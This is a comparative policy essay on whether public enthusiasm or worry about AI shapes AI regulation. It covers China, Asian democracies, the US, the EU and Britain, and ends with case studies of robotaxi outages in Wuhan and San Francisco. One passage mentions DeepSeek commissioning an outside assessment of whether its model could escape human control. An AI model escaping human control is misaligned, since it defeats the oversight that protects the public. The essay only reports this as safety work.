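The government also allows companies to publish the weights of their best models, which lets anyone with enough computing power download them and remove the safeguards. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop this and has evidently decided that the risk is acceptable for now. Open models bring Chinese companies users and prestige abroad. Officials may also think they have time, because Chinese models are some months behind American ones and any new danger should appear in the United States first.

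Voluntary safety work by Chinese companies was scarce until recently. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, a 2024 international pledge on managing severe risks, had fulfilled them. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis in which only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer.

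Several companies then took new safety measures. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. Thorbecke attributes these measures to the debate abroad and to growing pressure at home, where officials were planning a law covering AI's full life cycle. Her examples of domestic pressure come from officials, a company founder and researchers, not the wider public.

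The planned law could fill some of the gaps. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main economic planning agency, said that developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that Wang also promised transition periods to reduce the burden on companies, and "sandboxes" for supervised experiments. The government has not published a draft. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) mentions two articles in state media in April which argued that a comprehensive law would be too rigid or premature.

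### Who shaped the rules on AI companions

The rules on human-like AI are the best place to look for public influence in China, because many families have opinions about such products and the government published both a draft, in December 2025, and the final text, in April 2026. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes the draft and the lively discussion it caused among Chinese AI companies and commentators.

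| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | AI that imitates people and interacts emotionally | Only continuing emotional interaction, with exemptions for study and work tools |
| User threatens suicide | A human operator must take over | The company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training models on users' conversations | Separate consent for conversation data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
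| Children | One mode for all minors | Different modes by age, parental consent under 14, and no virtual partners or relatives |

The first three changes made the rules easier for companies to follow. Geopolitechs had warned that the original consent requirement would make valuable training data almost impossible to obtain, and the final version mostly fixed this. AI Safety in China also concludes that officials dropped requirements that would have been hard to meet at scale.

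Only the rules for children became stricter. Chinese parents may have asked for this during the consultation, but in the official explanation of the draft, Li Qiangzhi of a government-linked research institute instead cited Italy's penalties against the companion app Replika and US lawsuits accusing another app, Character.AI, of encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. If that explanation is accurate, anger in other countries influenced Chinese rules, since a government can learn from accidents abroad even when its own public is not alarmed.

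### Does China disprove the complacency claim?

China disproves the simplest version of the claim, that a country with an enthusiastic public will have few AI rules. Its public is the most excited of the four. Before launching a chatbot, its companies must meet requirements that no other country discussed here imposes. China also kept adding rules while enthusiasm was high.

One objection is that these rules come from the state's own aims and would exist whatever people felt about AI. SCSP, an American policy group, makes this case in detail in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), arguing that Americans debate safety against speed, while the main Chinese debate is control against speed. The Party wants people and businesses to adopt AI quickly, with a target of more than 70% uptake of AI agents and similar products by 2027, but it doesn't want to lose control of information and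 social order. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to manipulate opinion. SCSP also finds that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking rules on political content than about a future model becoming dangerous.

This reply is persuasive about the filing system and much of the labeling campaign. It is less persuasive about child protection, because the Party could keep control of information without banning virtual girlfriends for teenagers. Officials may simply want to prevent harm, as officials elsewhere do.

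The public could also influence the rules without asking for regulation. Chen warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Wang promised that the government would monitor AI's effect on jobs and support workers who lose out. Both seem to be trying to prevent public anger, much as Chinese county officials responded to threats of collective action in the experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu.

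The influence may even run from laws to public opinion. Chinese respondents in the KPMG survey were the most likely to know that AI rules existed, and that knowledge could be one reason they feel relaxed about AI.

The gaps in China's rules fit the complacency claim better. A government that controls information has its own reasons to regulate political content, but it has less reason to publish the penalties it imposes, let independent experts criticize companies it favors or slow down a promising model over a distant danger. A worried public could make the most difference in these areas, and they are the least developed in China. However, the weak rules on severe risks have other plausible causes, including the commercial success of open models and the belief that American companies will meet the dangers first. China's example shows that a state can regulate heavily without much public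 pressure, but we can't tell from it whether more pressure would have produced better protection from severe risks.

### South Korea's law with a grace period

South Korea is a fairer test, because its voters can remove their government and most of its people are excited about AI products. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, combining 19 earlier bills, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. It has four main sets of duties:

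- Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, and must label AI-generated content.
- Companies using high-impact AI, in areas such as hiring, lending, medical care and nuclear facilities, must manage its risks, explain its results as far as possible and keep humans in charge.
- Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and prepare to respond to safety incidents.
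- Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea.

Unlike any of China's binding rules, the third duty directly addresses powerful models. But the developer assesses its own model, and the government can fine a company for breaking this duty only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The science ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so companies could expect none before January 2027.

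Ministers and lawmakers from both main parties presented the law mainly as a way to make South Korea a leading AI power and give companies clear rules. Startups complained that they weren't ready, and the grace period addressed this concern. Civil society groups wanted outright bans on the most dangerous uses and stronger rights for people harmed by AI decisions, and got neither. Organized interests seem to have shaped the details, which fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics.

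South Koreans forced their government to act on a different AI harm. In August 2024 journalists revealed that users of the messaging app Telegram were sharing fake sexual images of students, teachers and soldiers. Women protested in Seoul, and by the end of September the National Assembly had made it a crime to possess or watch such material, punishable by up to three years in prison. The public's enthusiasm for AI products clearly did not make it tolerate every harm from them, even though it let a lenient general law pass quietly.

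### Japan and India

Japan's 2025 AI law mostly promotes AI. It created a national AI headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a plan for AI research and use. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, and officials may investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and give advice or guidance. The law sets no penalty for ignoring this advice, though privacy, copyright and criminal laws still apply.

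Japan's government justified the law partly by citing the country's slow adoption of AI and many people's unease about it. Officials treated this unease as an obstacle to adoption that trust and good guidance could remove. Many Japanese people consider their safeguards inadequate, but without much nervousness, their dissatisfaction may put little pressure on politicians. Japan's case suggests that calm could weaken demand for binding rules even where excitement is modest. Another explanation for Japan's approach is that the government already preferred guidance to penalties before the public had used chatbots.

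India fits the complacency claim best. Its public is excited about AI, mostly satisfied with the safeguards and inclined to think there is too much regulation. In November 2025 the information technology ministry published AI governance guidelines that favor innovation over restraint and rely on existing laws and voluntary safeguards by companies. The ministry also proposed a central coordinating group and a role for India's AI Safety Institute, but the guidelines don't require developers to test frontier models.

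An earlier episode suggests that business influenced this approach more than public mood did. In March 2024 the ministry told platforms to get government permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models. Founders and investors protested, no comparable public campaign defended the requirement, and the ministry dropped it about two weeks later.

Deepfakes were an exception in India, as in South Korea. In November 2023 a fake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry, and ministers promised new rules. The government issued binding ones in February 2026 by amending its internet rules. Platforms and AI tools must label realistic synthetic content, and large social networks must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. Platforms must remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order, down from 36 hours. A platform that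 fails to comply can lose its protection from liability for what its users post, which could cost it much more than South Korea's fines.

Public anger helped put deepfakes on the Indian government's agenda, but the final rule came more than two years later, so it is hard to say how much the anger shaped it. Companies again influenced the details. After they objected, the government dropped a draft requirement that labels cover at least a tenth of an image. The three-hour deadline also gives officials a faster way to remove speech they dislike, so in India, as in China, protecting people from fakes and controlling information can be hard to separate.

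### Singapore and Vietnam

Singapore and Vietnam are each dominated by one party, but their AI policies differ. Singapore has no general AI law. It publishes detailed voluntary frameworks and testing tools for companies, and relies on existing regulators in fields such as finance and health. One of its few binding rules specifically on AI content, passed in October 2024, bans realistic fakes of election candidates during campaigns. Social media companies that disobey an order to remove them face fines of up to S$1 million. The government proposed the ban after seeing deepfakes in elections abroad, much as China pointed to foreign lawsuits over chatbots. Many Singaporeans may want more protection than they have, but they could be willing to wait for it because they have high trust in the government.

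Vietnam's National Assembly, which the Communist Party controls, passed a general AI law in December 2025, effective March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk, sets the heaviest duties for the highest-risk ones, and promotes a domestic AI industry. The main push for the law came from the government and its science ministry.

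## Laws in countries with anxious publics

Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law that requires developers to test their most powerful AI models, even though people in both countries are much more likely to be nervous about AI products than excited by them. If public enthusiasm leads to weak AI rules, public worry should lead to strong ones. The EU does require such testing, but the European Commission proposed its AI law before most people had used a chatbot, and the EU has since postponed many of the law's duties.

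### What Americans told pollsters in fall 2026

In late September 2026, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Few respondents would have seen slower development as a cost, since 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A question that mentioned higher prices or lost investment would have been a harder test of support for the standards.

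Quinnipiac also found that 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Respondents didn't have to choose between safety and staying ahead. A few days earlier, Reuters/Ipsos had asked 1,277 adults to make almost exactly that choice. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reports that 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. The 23% might have been higher if the question had named China.

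AP-NORC, which recruits its panel at random, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% found it too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% found it too slow. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard-Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. "Bipartisan" is an appealing word, so an ordinary federal agency might have been less popular.

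A second Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on October 5, asked registered voters how well officials were handling the issue. The Taiwanese site Yam News (2026) reports that 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Among Democratic voters, 80% supported stricter regulation, as did 61% of Republican voters.

These majorities put less pressure on officials than their size suggests. In a September poll for a new group launched by Alex Bores, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Worried voters also have no obvious party to turn to. AP-NORC found that only 31% of adults approved of President Donald Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a better job, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Voters who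 are angry about weak AI rules can punish the party in power only by helping the other party, and they have little reason to do that if they expect it to do no better.

### Federal promises and the missing law

No US federal statute requires an AI company to test a model for dangerous abilities, report a serious incident or hold back a model that fails a test. General laws on fraud, discrimination and medical devices still apply to AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. As in South Korea and India, legislators moved fastest on deepfakes, a harm that is easy to picture and has identifiable victims.

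For the most powerful models, Trump has relied on requests and voluntary agreements. In a June 2026 order, he asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess these models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, independent auditors to check them, and board committees to review the auditors' reports. Some companies were already doing some of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for breaking the promises.

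Trump's statements that fall pointed in different directions:

- On September 14, according to the Associated Press, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".
- On September 29, the day of the accord, he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. He also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains.
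- On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
- In early November, Reuters reported, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China.
- On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

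Public worry probably had some influence on the White House. NPR describes the September meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, two weeks after Trump dismissed the most serious of them. So far that influence has changed what officials say and what companies promise, but not the companies' federal legal duties. The accord could reduce pressure for a law if voters mistake it for one.

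Congress may go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that senators from both parties were drafting in September. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests, which could determine how much the law achieves. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, had canceled a session to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

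### Attempts to override state laws

State legislatures have done more than Congress, and companies and Republican leaders have repeatedly tried to override them.

- **May to July 2025.** The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.
- **November 2025.** House Republican leaders looked for a way to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, covers this second attempt, which also failed.
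- **December 2025.** Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) notes that California had the most to lose, having enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.
- **June 2026.** The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
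- **September 2026.** The Senate draft with the power to block models would also override state AI laws.

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase such laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), which would leave only Congress or the courts able to do so.

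The 99–1 vote is the best sign that resistance to the AI industry can win in Washington. Governors and attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, as did child safety campaigners and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. But they only had to block a proposal, which is much easier than passing one because most new federal laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Public worry may therefore do more to protect existing safety measures than to create new ones.

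### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main American laws on severe risks from AI. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety plan, disclose information about frontier models |
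| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must explain how they test for such dangers and what they will do if they find them. Each developer writes its own plan, so some plans can promise much more than others. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its promises, but the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just reaches the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. Neither state law sets the independent safety standards that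 86% of Americans supported in the Quinnipiac poll.

There is little evidence that public opinion decided whether these laws passed. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes before training a powerful model and to be able to shut it down. Supporters published polls in which large majorities of Californians favored the bill, and business groups published one with different wording that found more opposition than support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, largely followed their recommendation to start with transparency. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. The bill itself changed most between the veto and the signature, along with part of the industry's attitude to it.

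New York followed a similar path. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after legislators accepted changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Supporters had again cited favorable polls. Public opinion may have helped both states' bills pass, since legislators like Bores evidently thought AI safety was popular, but it didn't protect the strictest provisions.

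California's law also suggests that a large AI industry does not always lead to weak rules. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there, which gives the state's legislators more power over them and more reason to fear driving them away. Democrats control the governments of both states that have imposed these duties, even though most Republicans also want stricter regulation, so party control may explain the laws better than public worry does.

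### The European Union wrote its law first

The EU's AI Act began too early to have originated in fear of chatbots. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, shortly before she became president of the European Commission. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later.

European opinion was fairly favorable when this work began. In a 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Commission's survey of opinion across the EU, 61% of people had a positive view of robots and AI, and 88% agreed that these technologies needed careful management. Officials could therefore point to wide support for rules, but that support was mild and came from people who mostly liked the technology. These results fit better with the view that people can welcome AI and still want safeguards than with the claim that fear produces strict laws.

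The Commission had its own reasons to act. It feared that EU countries would pass conflicting AI laws and divide the single market. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had also encouraged officials to believe that companies around the world would adapt to European rules. Officials modeled much of the AI Act on product-safety law, which already required makers of machinery and toys to check their products before selling them.

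Campaigners influenced some parts of the Act. A coalition called Reclaim Your Face demanded a ban on facial recognition in public places, and the final law restricts police use of it, with exceptions. But the coalition's official petition gathered fewer than 100,000 of the million signatures it needed. The coalition probably influenced the law by persuading members of the European Parliament, without much pressure from the wider public.

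ChatGPT did lead legislators to add duties for general-purpose models in 2023, though weaker ones than the Parliament wanted. The 2021 proposal had contained almost nothing on these models. Developers of the most powerful ones must now evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times California's penalty for one violation.

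### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems such as AI that screens job applicants, grades exams or decides who gets a loan. Companies will have to manage the risks of these systems, keep records and ensure human oversight.

| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
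| Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and lending | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Europeans were still worried about AI. In the KPMG survey, for example, only a third of Germans considered AI safeguards adequate, a smaller share than in 2022. The pressure for delay had other causes. The bodies that write technical standards were late, so companies did not know exactly how to comply. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Many European leaders also feared that heavy regulation was leaving the EU behind the United States and China.

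Politicians who voted for the delay risked little, because most people in the KPMG survey didn't know of any AI rules in their own country. Culpepper expects business to win in this way when voters aren't paying attention.

In the same amendment, legislators also banned AI apps that create nude images of people without their consent. The ban followed an outcry in January 2026 over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok, and it began to apply on December 2, 2026. European officials quickly banned a product that disgusted many voters while delaying technical duties that few voters understood, so public pressure seems to have worked on the issue that was easiest to see.

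Public worry may still have helped the AI Act survive. The EU postponed the high-risk duties instead of repealing them, and left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. If the public had been less worried, companies might have won more concessions, although the officials who had spent years writing the law also had reasons to defend it.

### Why nervous Britain has no general AI law

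Britain is the worst fit for the claim that worry produces strong rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, the British were the most likely to choose safety over innovation. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that the share of Britons excited about AI products fell eight points between 2025 and 2026. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026.

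British governments of both main parties have nevertheless avoided a general AI law. In 2023 a Conservative government published five principles for AI, including safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them in fields such as finance, medicine and data protection. It also set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models with the companies' cooperation. The institute has no power to make a company submit a model or to block a model's release.

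The Labour Party won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise that July, then put off the bill. There are several likely reasons:

- **Growth.** The government made AI central to its plan for reviving a weak economy, and wanted American companies to build data centers in Britain.
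- **Relations with Washington.** British newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration, which opposes strict rules.
- **Existing institutions.** Ministers can point to the AI Security Institute and the sector regulators as evidence that someone is already dealing with the risks.
- **No penalty from voters.** The Conservatives had also rejected a general law, so people who wanted one could not get it by returning to the previous government.

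Many Britons worry about AI's effect on jobs and the economy, which a law on testing powerful models would not address. Ipsos found that 56% expect AI to make the job market worse over the next three to five years, and only 18% expect it to improve the economy. Britons also seem to worry more about the country than about themselves. Only 22% of British workers think AI is likely to replace them in their current job within five years, compared with 35% across the 32 countries. People have less reason to protest if they expect AI to harm other people's jobs but not their own.

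Groups with more at stake have had better results, and organized anger about a specific harm has been much more effective than general nervousness. In 2025 musicians, authors and their allies in the House of Lords held up a government data bill for months because they wanted protection against AI companies using their work without permission. When the Grok images caused outrage in January 2026, ministers promised within days to enforce a new offense of creating intimate images without consent.

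### Comparing the hopeful, calm and anxious countries

The table compares countries with different public moods. Germany represents the EU, whose law applies there. The last column is a judgment about what mattered most.

| Country | Excited, % (Ipsos, 2026) | Nervous, % (Ipsos, 2026) | Binding duties on AI developers | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | 40 | Security assessments, labels, protections in AI companions | State control, social stability |
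| India | 79 | 63 | Labels on synthetic content | Growth, and anger over deepfakes |
| South Korea | 74 | 40 | Risk management for powerful and high-impact AI, with small fines | Industrial policy |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | No AI-specific duty with a penalty | Promotion of AI use |
| Germany | 37 | 41 | Risk management and incident reporting, with large fines | The Commission's aims for the single market |
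| United States | 33 | 64 | None nationally for powerful models; safety plans and incident reports under state laws | Growth and rivalry with China; state legislators |
| Britain | 29 | 62 | None specific to powerful models | Growth and American investment |
| Singapore | not compared | not compared | Few, such as a ban on election deepfakes | Trust in existing regulators |
| Vietnam | not compared | not compared | Duties that rise with a system's risk | Government plans for the industry |

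Among the seven countries with figures, only China, South Korea and Germany have national duties to assess and reduce risks from AI systems. Their levels of nervousness are 40%, 40% and 41%. The three most nervous countries, India, the United States and Britain, have no such national duties. If worry produced strong rules, we would expect the opposite.

The rules may have reassured people, but that explanation fits Germany and South Korea poorly. Most Germans don't consider their safeguards adequate, and South Korea's law had been in force for only two months when Ipsos began its survey. The pattern could also be a coincidence. If we assigned three such laws to seven countries at random, none would go to the three most nervous countries in 4 of the 35 possible combinations, about one time in nine.

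Other differences between the countries could hide a real effect of public mood:

- **Income.** India is much poorer than the rest, and its government may value growth more highly whatever its people feel. Income can't explain the whole pattern, because rich countries appear on both sides.
- **Political regime.** China's leaders can impose rules that no voter requested. Leaving China out removes one of only three countries with the relevant duties.
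- **Size of the AI industry.** The United States has more to lose from slowing its developers than Germany does. But China also has a large industry and regulates it heavily, as does California within the United States.
- **Legal tradition.** India, Britain and the United States all inherited English common law, which leaves more to courts and existing regulators. That could explain why all three lack a general AI law, even if nervousness has no effect.

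If each of these four factors had just two values, there would be 16 possible combinations, and seven countries could cover at most seven of them. No statistical method can separate the factors with so little data. Counting countries also treats a detailed law with weak enforcement as equal to a short one that regulators apply strictly.

Britain shows that a country can have a nervous public without strict AI rules, and China is the reverse case. But we can't tell from a few countries how much public mood matters on average, or what Britain's rules would look like if its people were as excited as China's.

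Comparing American states would be a better test. The 50 states share a federal constitution and much of the same national news, but they differ in public worry about AI and in AI law. Researchers could survey residents of each state before its legislature considers a bill on AI testing, then check whether the more worried states pass stricter laws than other states controlled by the same party.

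## Speed of deployment and reactions to accidents

If optimism weakens public pressure, companies in optimistic countries should be able to deploy AI sooner, and governments there should be slower to restrict it when it fails. The evidence on speed is mixed, because the ranking of countries depends on which users researchers count. The prediction fits the evidence on accidents poorly. After a robotaxi breakdown that injured nobody, China reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses nationwide. California regulators let Waymo resume its robotaxi service a day after a breakdown that delayed an ambulance.

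### Who counts as a user

In the KPMG survey, 58% of employees across 47 countries said they used AI at work at least semiregularly. Stanford HAI reports that the share was above 80% in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and about half in most of Europe and North America. China and India are also among the countries most excited about AI, so enthusiasm and use seem to go together.

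Across whole populations, however, Stanford HAI finds that the share of people who use AI rises strongly with a country's income per person. Rich countries, many of them anxious about AI, therefore tend to have higher rates of use than poorer, more optimistic ones.

The two measures can both be right because they count different people. Suppose an online survey of employees reaches the best-connected 20% of a poor country and 50% of a rich one. In the poor country, 85% of that group and 5% of everyone else use AI. In the rich country, the figures are 50% and 20%. The survey would show the poor country ahead, 85% to 50%, but a count of the whole population would put it behind, 21% to 35%. The KPMG survey has this problem in Nigeria, for example.

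Sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap at work, since the differences between countries remain after the researchers adjust for age and education. But employers may matter more than the public mood. In India, 85% to 90% of employees said their organization supported AI through its strategy, training and governance. South Koreans, most of whom are excited about AI products, were among the least likely to report support for learning about AI. Using AI may also make people excited about it, rather than excitement leading them to use it.

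Nervousness doesn't seem to keep people from using AI at work. The share of Indians who were nervous about AI products rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country Ipsos surveyed, yet Indians are among the heaviest users.

None of these figures measures how carefully companies test AI before releasing it. Millions of office workers might use a chatbot that has passed a security assessment, while a far more dangerous model might have only a few hundred users inside the company that built it.

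### Votes against data centers

Public opposition to AI slows deployment most visibly when people can vote on data centers. In November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local data center measures across 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

That result probably overstates how hostile Americans are to data centers, because campaigners are most likely to force a vote where opposition is already strong. A restriction in one town may also just move the project to the next county. Even then, the company loses time finding a willing town and may have to offer it more.

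The news site Capital B reports that data center opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, concerns that would apply equally to a data center used for photo storage. A voter who cares only about bills should accept a data center that pays for its own power, even if the company uses it to train untested models.

Some voters may have opposed data centers to object to AI itself, since this was the only AI question on their ballot. Researchers could check this by comparing the results with votes on factories or warehouses that need similar amounts of power and water. If data centers do much worse, something about AI is adding to the opposition. Slower construction could help safety by delaying larger models, but only if developers or officials used the extra time well.

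### More than 100 stalled cars in Wuhan

Incident tolerance is how much harm or disruption a public and its government accept before restricting a technology. Robotaxis are a good case for studying it because China and the United States both have large fleets, and the cars' failures are visible to people on the street.

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, whose largest fully driverless zone in China is in Wuhan. On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan's streets. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car halted on an elevated ring road. After about half an hour, he received an automated message citing a network problem. He could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. His 20-minute trip took nearly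 two hours, and Baidu offered him two free rides and 40 yuan in vouchers.

Among the other passengers, one reached an operator within seconds of pressing the emergency button and received a refund, according to the Chinese site FintecDaily (2026). Another told reporters that the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, ifeng reports. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stationary cars.

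Officials then acted in several stages:

- **April 1.** Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended all its rides in Wuhan.
- **April 2.** A city transport official said that the authorities were investigating and would publish their findings.
- **April 14.** Three national ministries told local governments to inspect their own road-testing programs and improve their emergency plans, according to CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).
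- **April 29.** Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licenses for highly automated vehicles. As The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) explains, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities.

The freeze also held back Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide, which were not involved in the outage, though they kept running their existing services. The government never announced the freeze. Bloomberg's report relied on unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

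### How Chinese licensing resumed

The freeze lasted about three months. Regulators finished their industry-wide review in late June and then began issuing permits again in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Shenzhen had revised its law on May 25, during the freeze, to open the way for citywide robotaxis, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). In October, Guangzhou approved citywide trials by the carmaker XPENG, according to Monika's *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (2026).

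Baidu's return to Wuhan was more cautious. Residents saw its cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers inside. By August 3 passengers could order rides again, but only in three districts away from the busiest parts of the city.

The government has not published the conditions for new permits. By early September it had not explained the outage, despite the promise of April 2, and Baidu had not explained it either. If a software fault caused the outage, other companies can't check their own cars for it, and passengers have to trust that someone has fixed it.

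The industry ministry set the clearest conditions in a national safety standard issued on August 4, China's first mandatory one for self-driving cars. Companies will have to manage safety throughout a vehicle's life and test the vehicle in simulation, on closed courses and on real roads before deployment, according to China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The standard takes effect on July 1, presumably in 2027.

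Officials had drafted the standard before the Wuhan outage, so the outage didn't start the process. The ministry published the draft in February, and its consultation closed on April 13, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements* (2026). The outage may still have made the final version stricter or sped up its release.

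Responsibility for future failures is also shifting. On August 25, China's national legislature began reviewing a draft traffic law that would hold manufacturers and importers responsible for violations that occur while a car is driving itself. A company that blamed another cause would have to prove it. A week earlier, FintecDaily reports, Baidu updated the risk notice in its app. The notice lists network failures, hacking and power cuts as known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a ride.

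### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars sent the company's remote staff requests to confirm what the cars should do. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited at intersections and in traffic lanes.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with state regulators, is the best account of the effects. Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area had 1,593 stalls of more than two minutes. The cars moved again on their own in 96% of these cases. In the rest, about 64, someone probably had to come and move the car.

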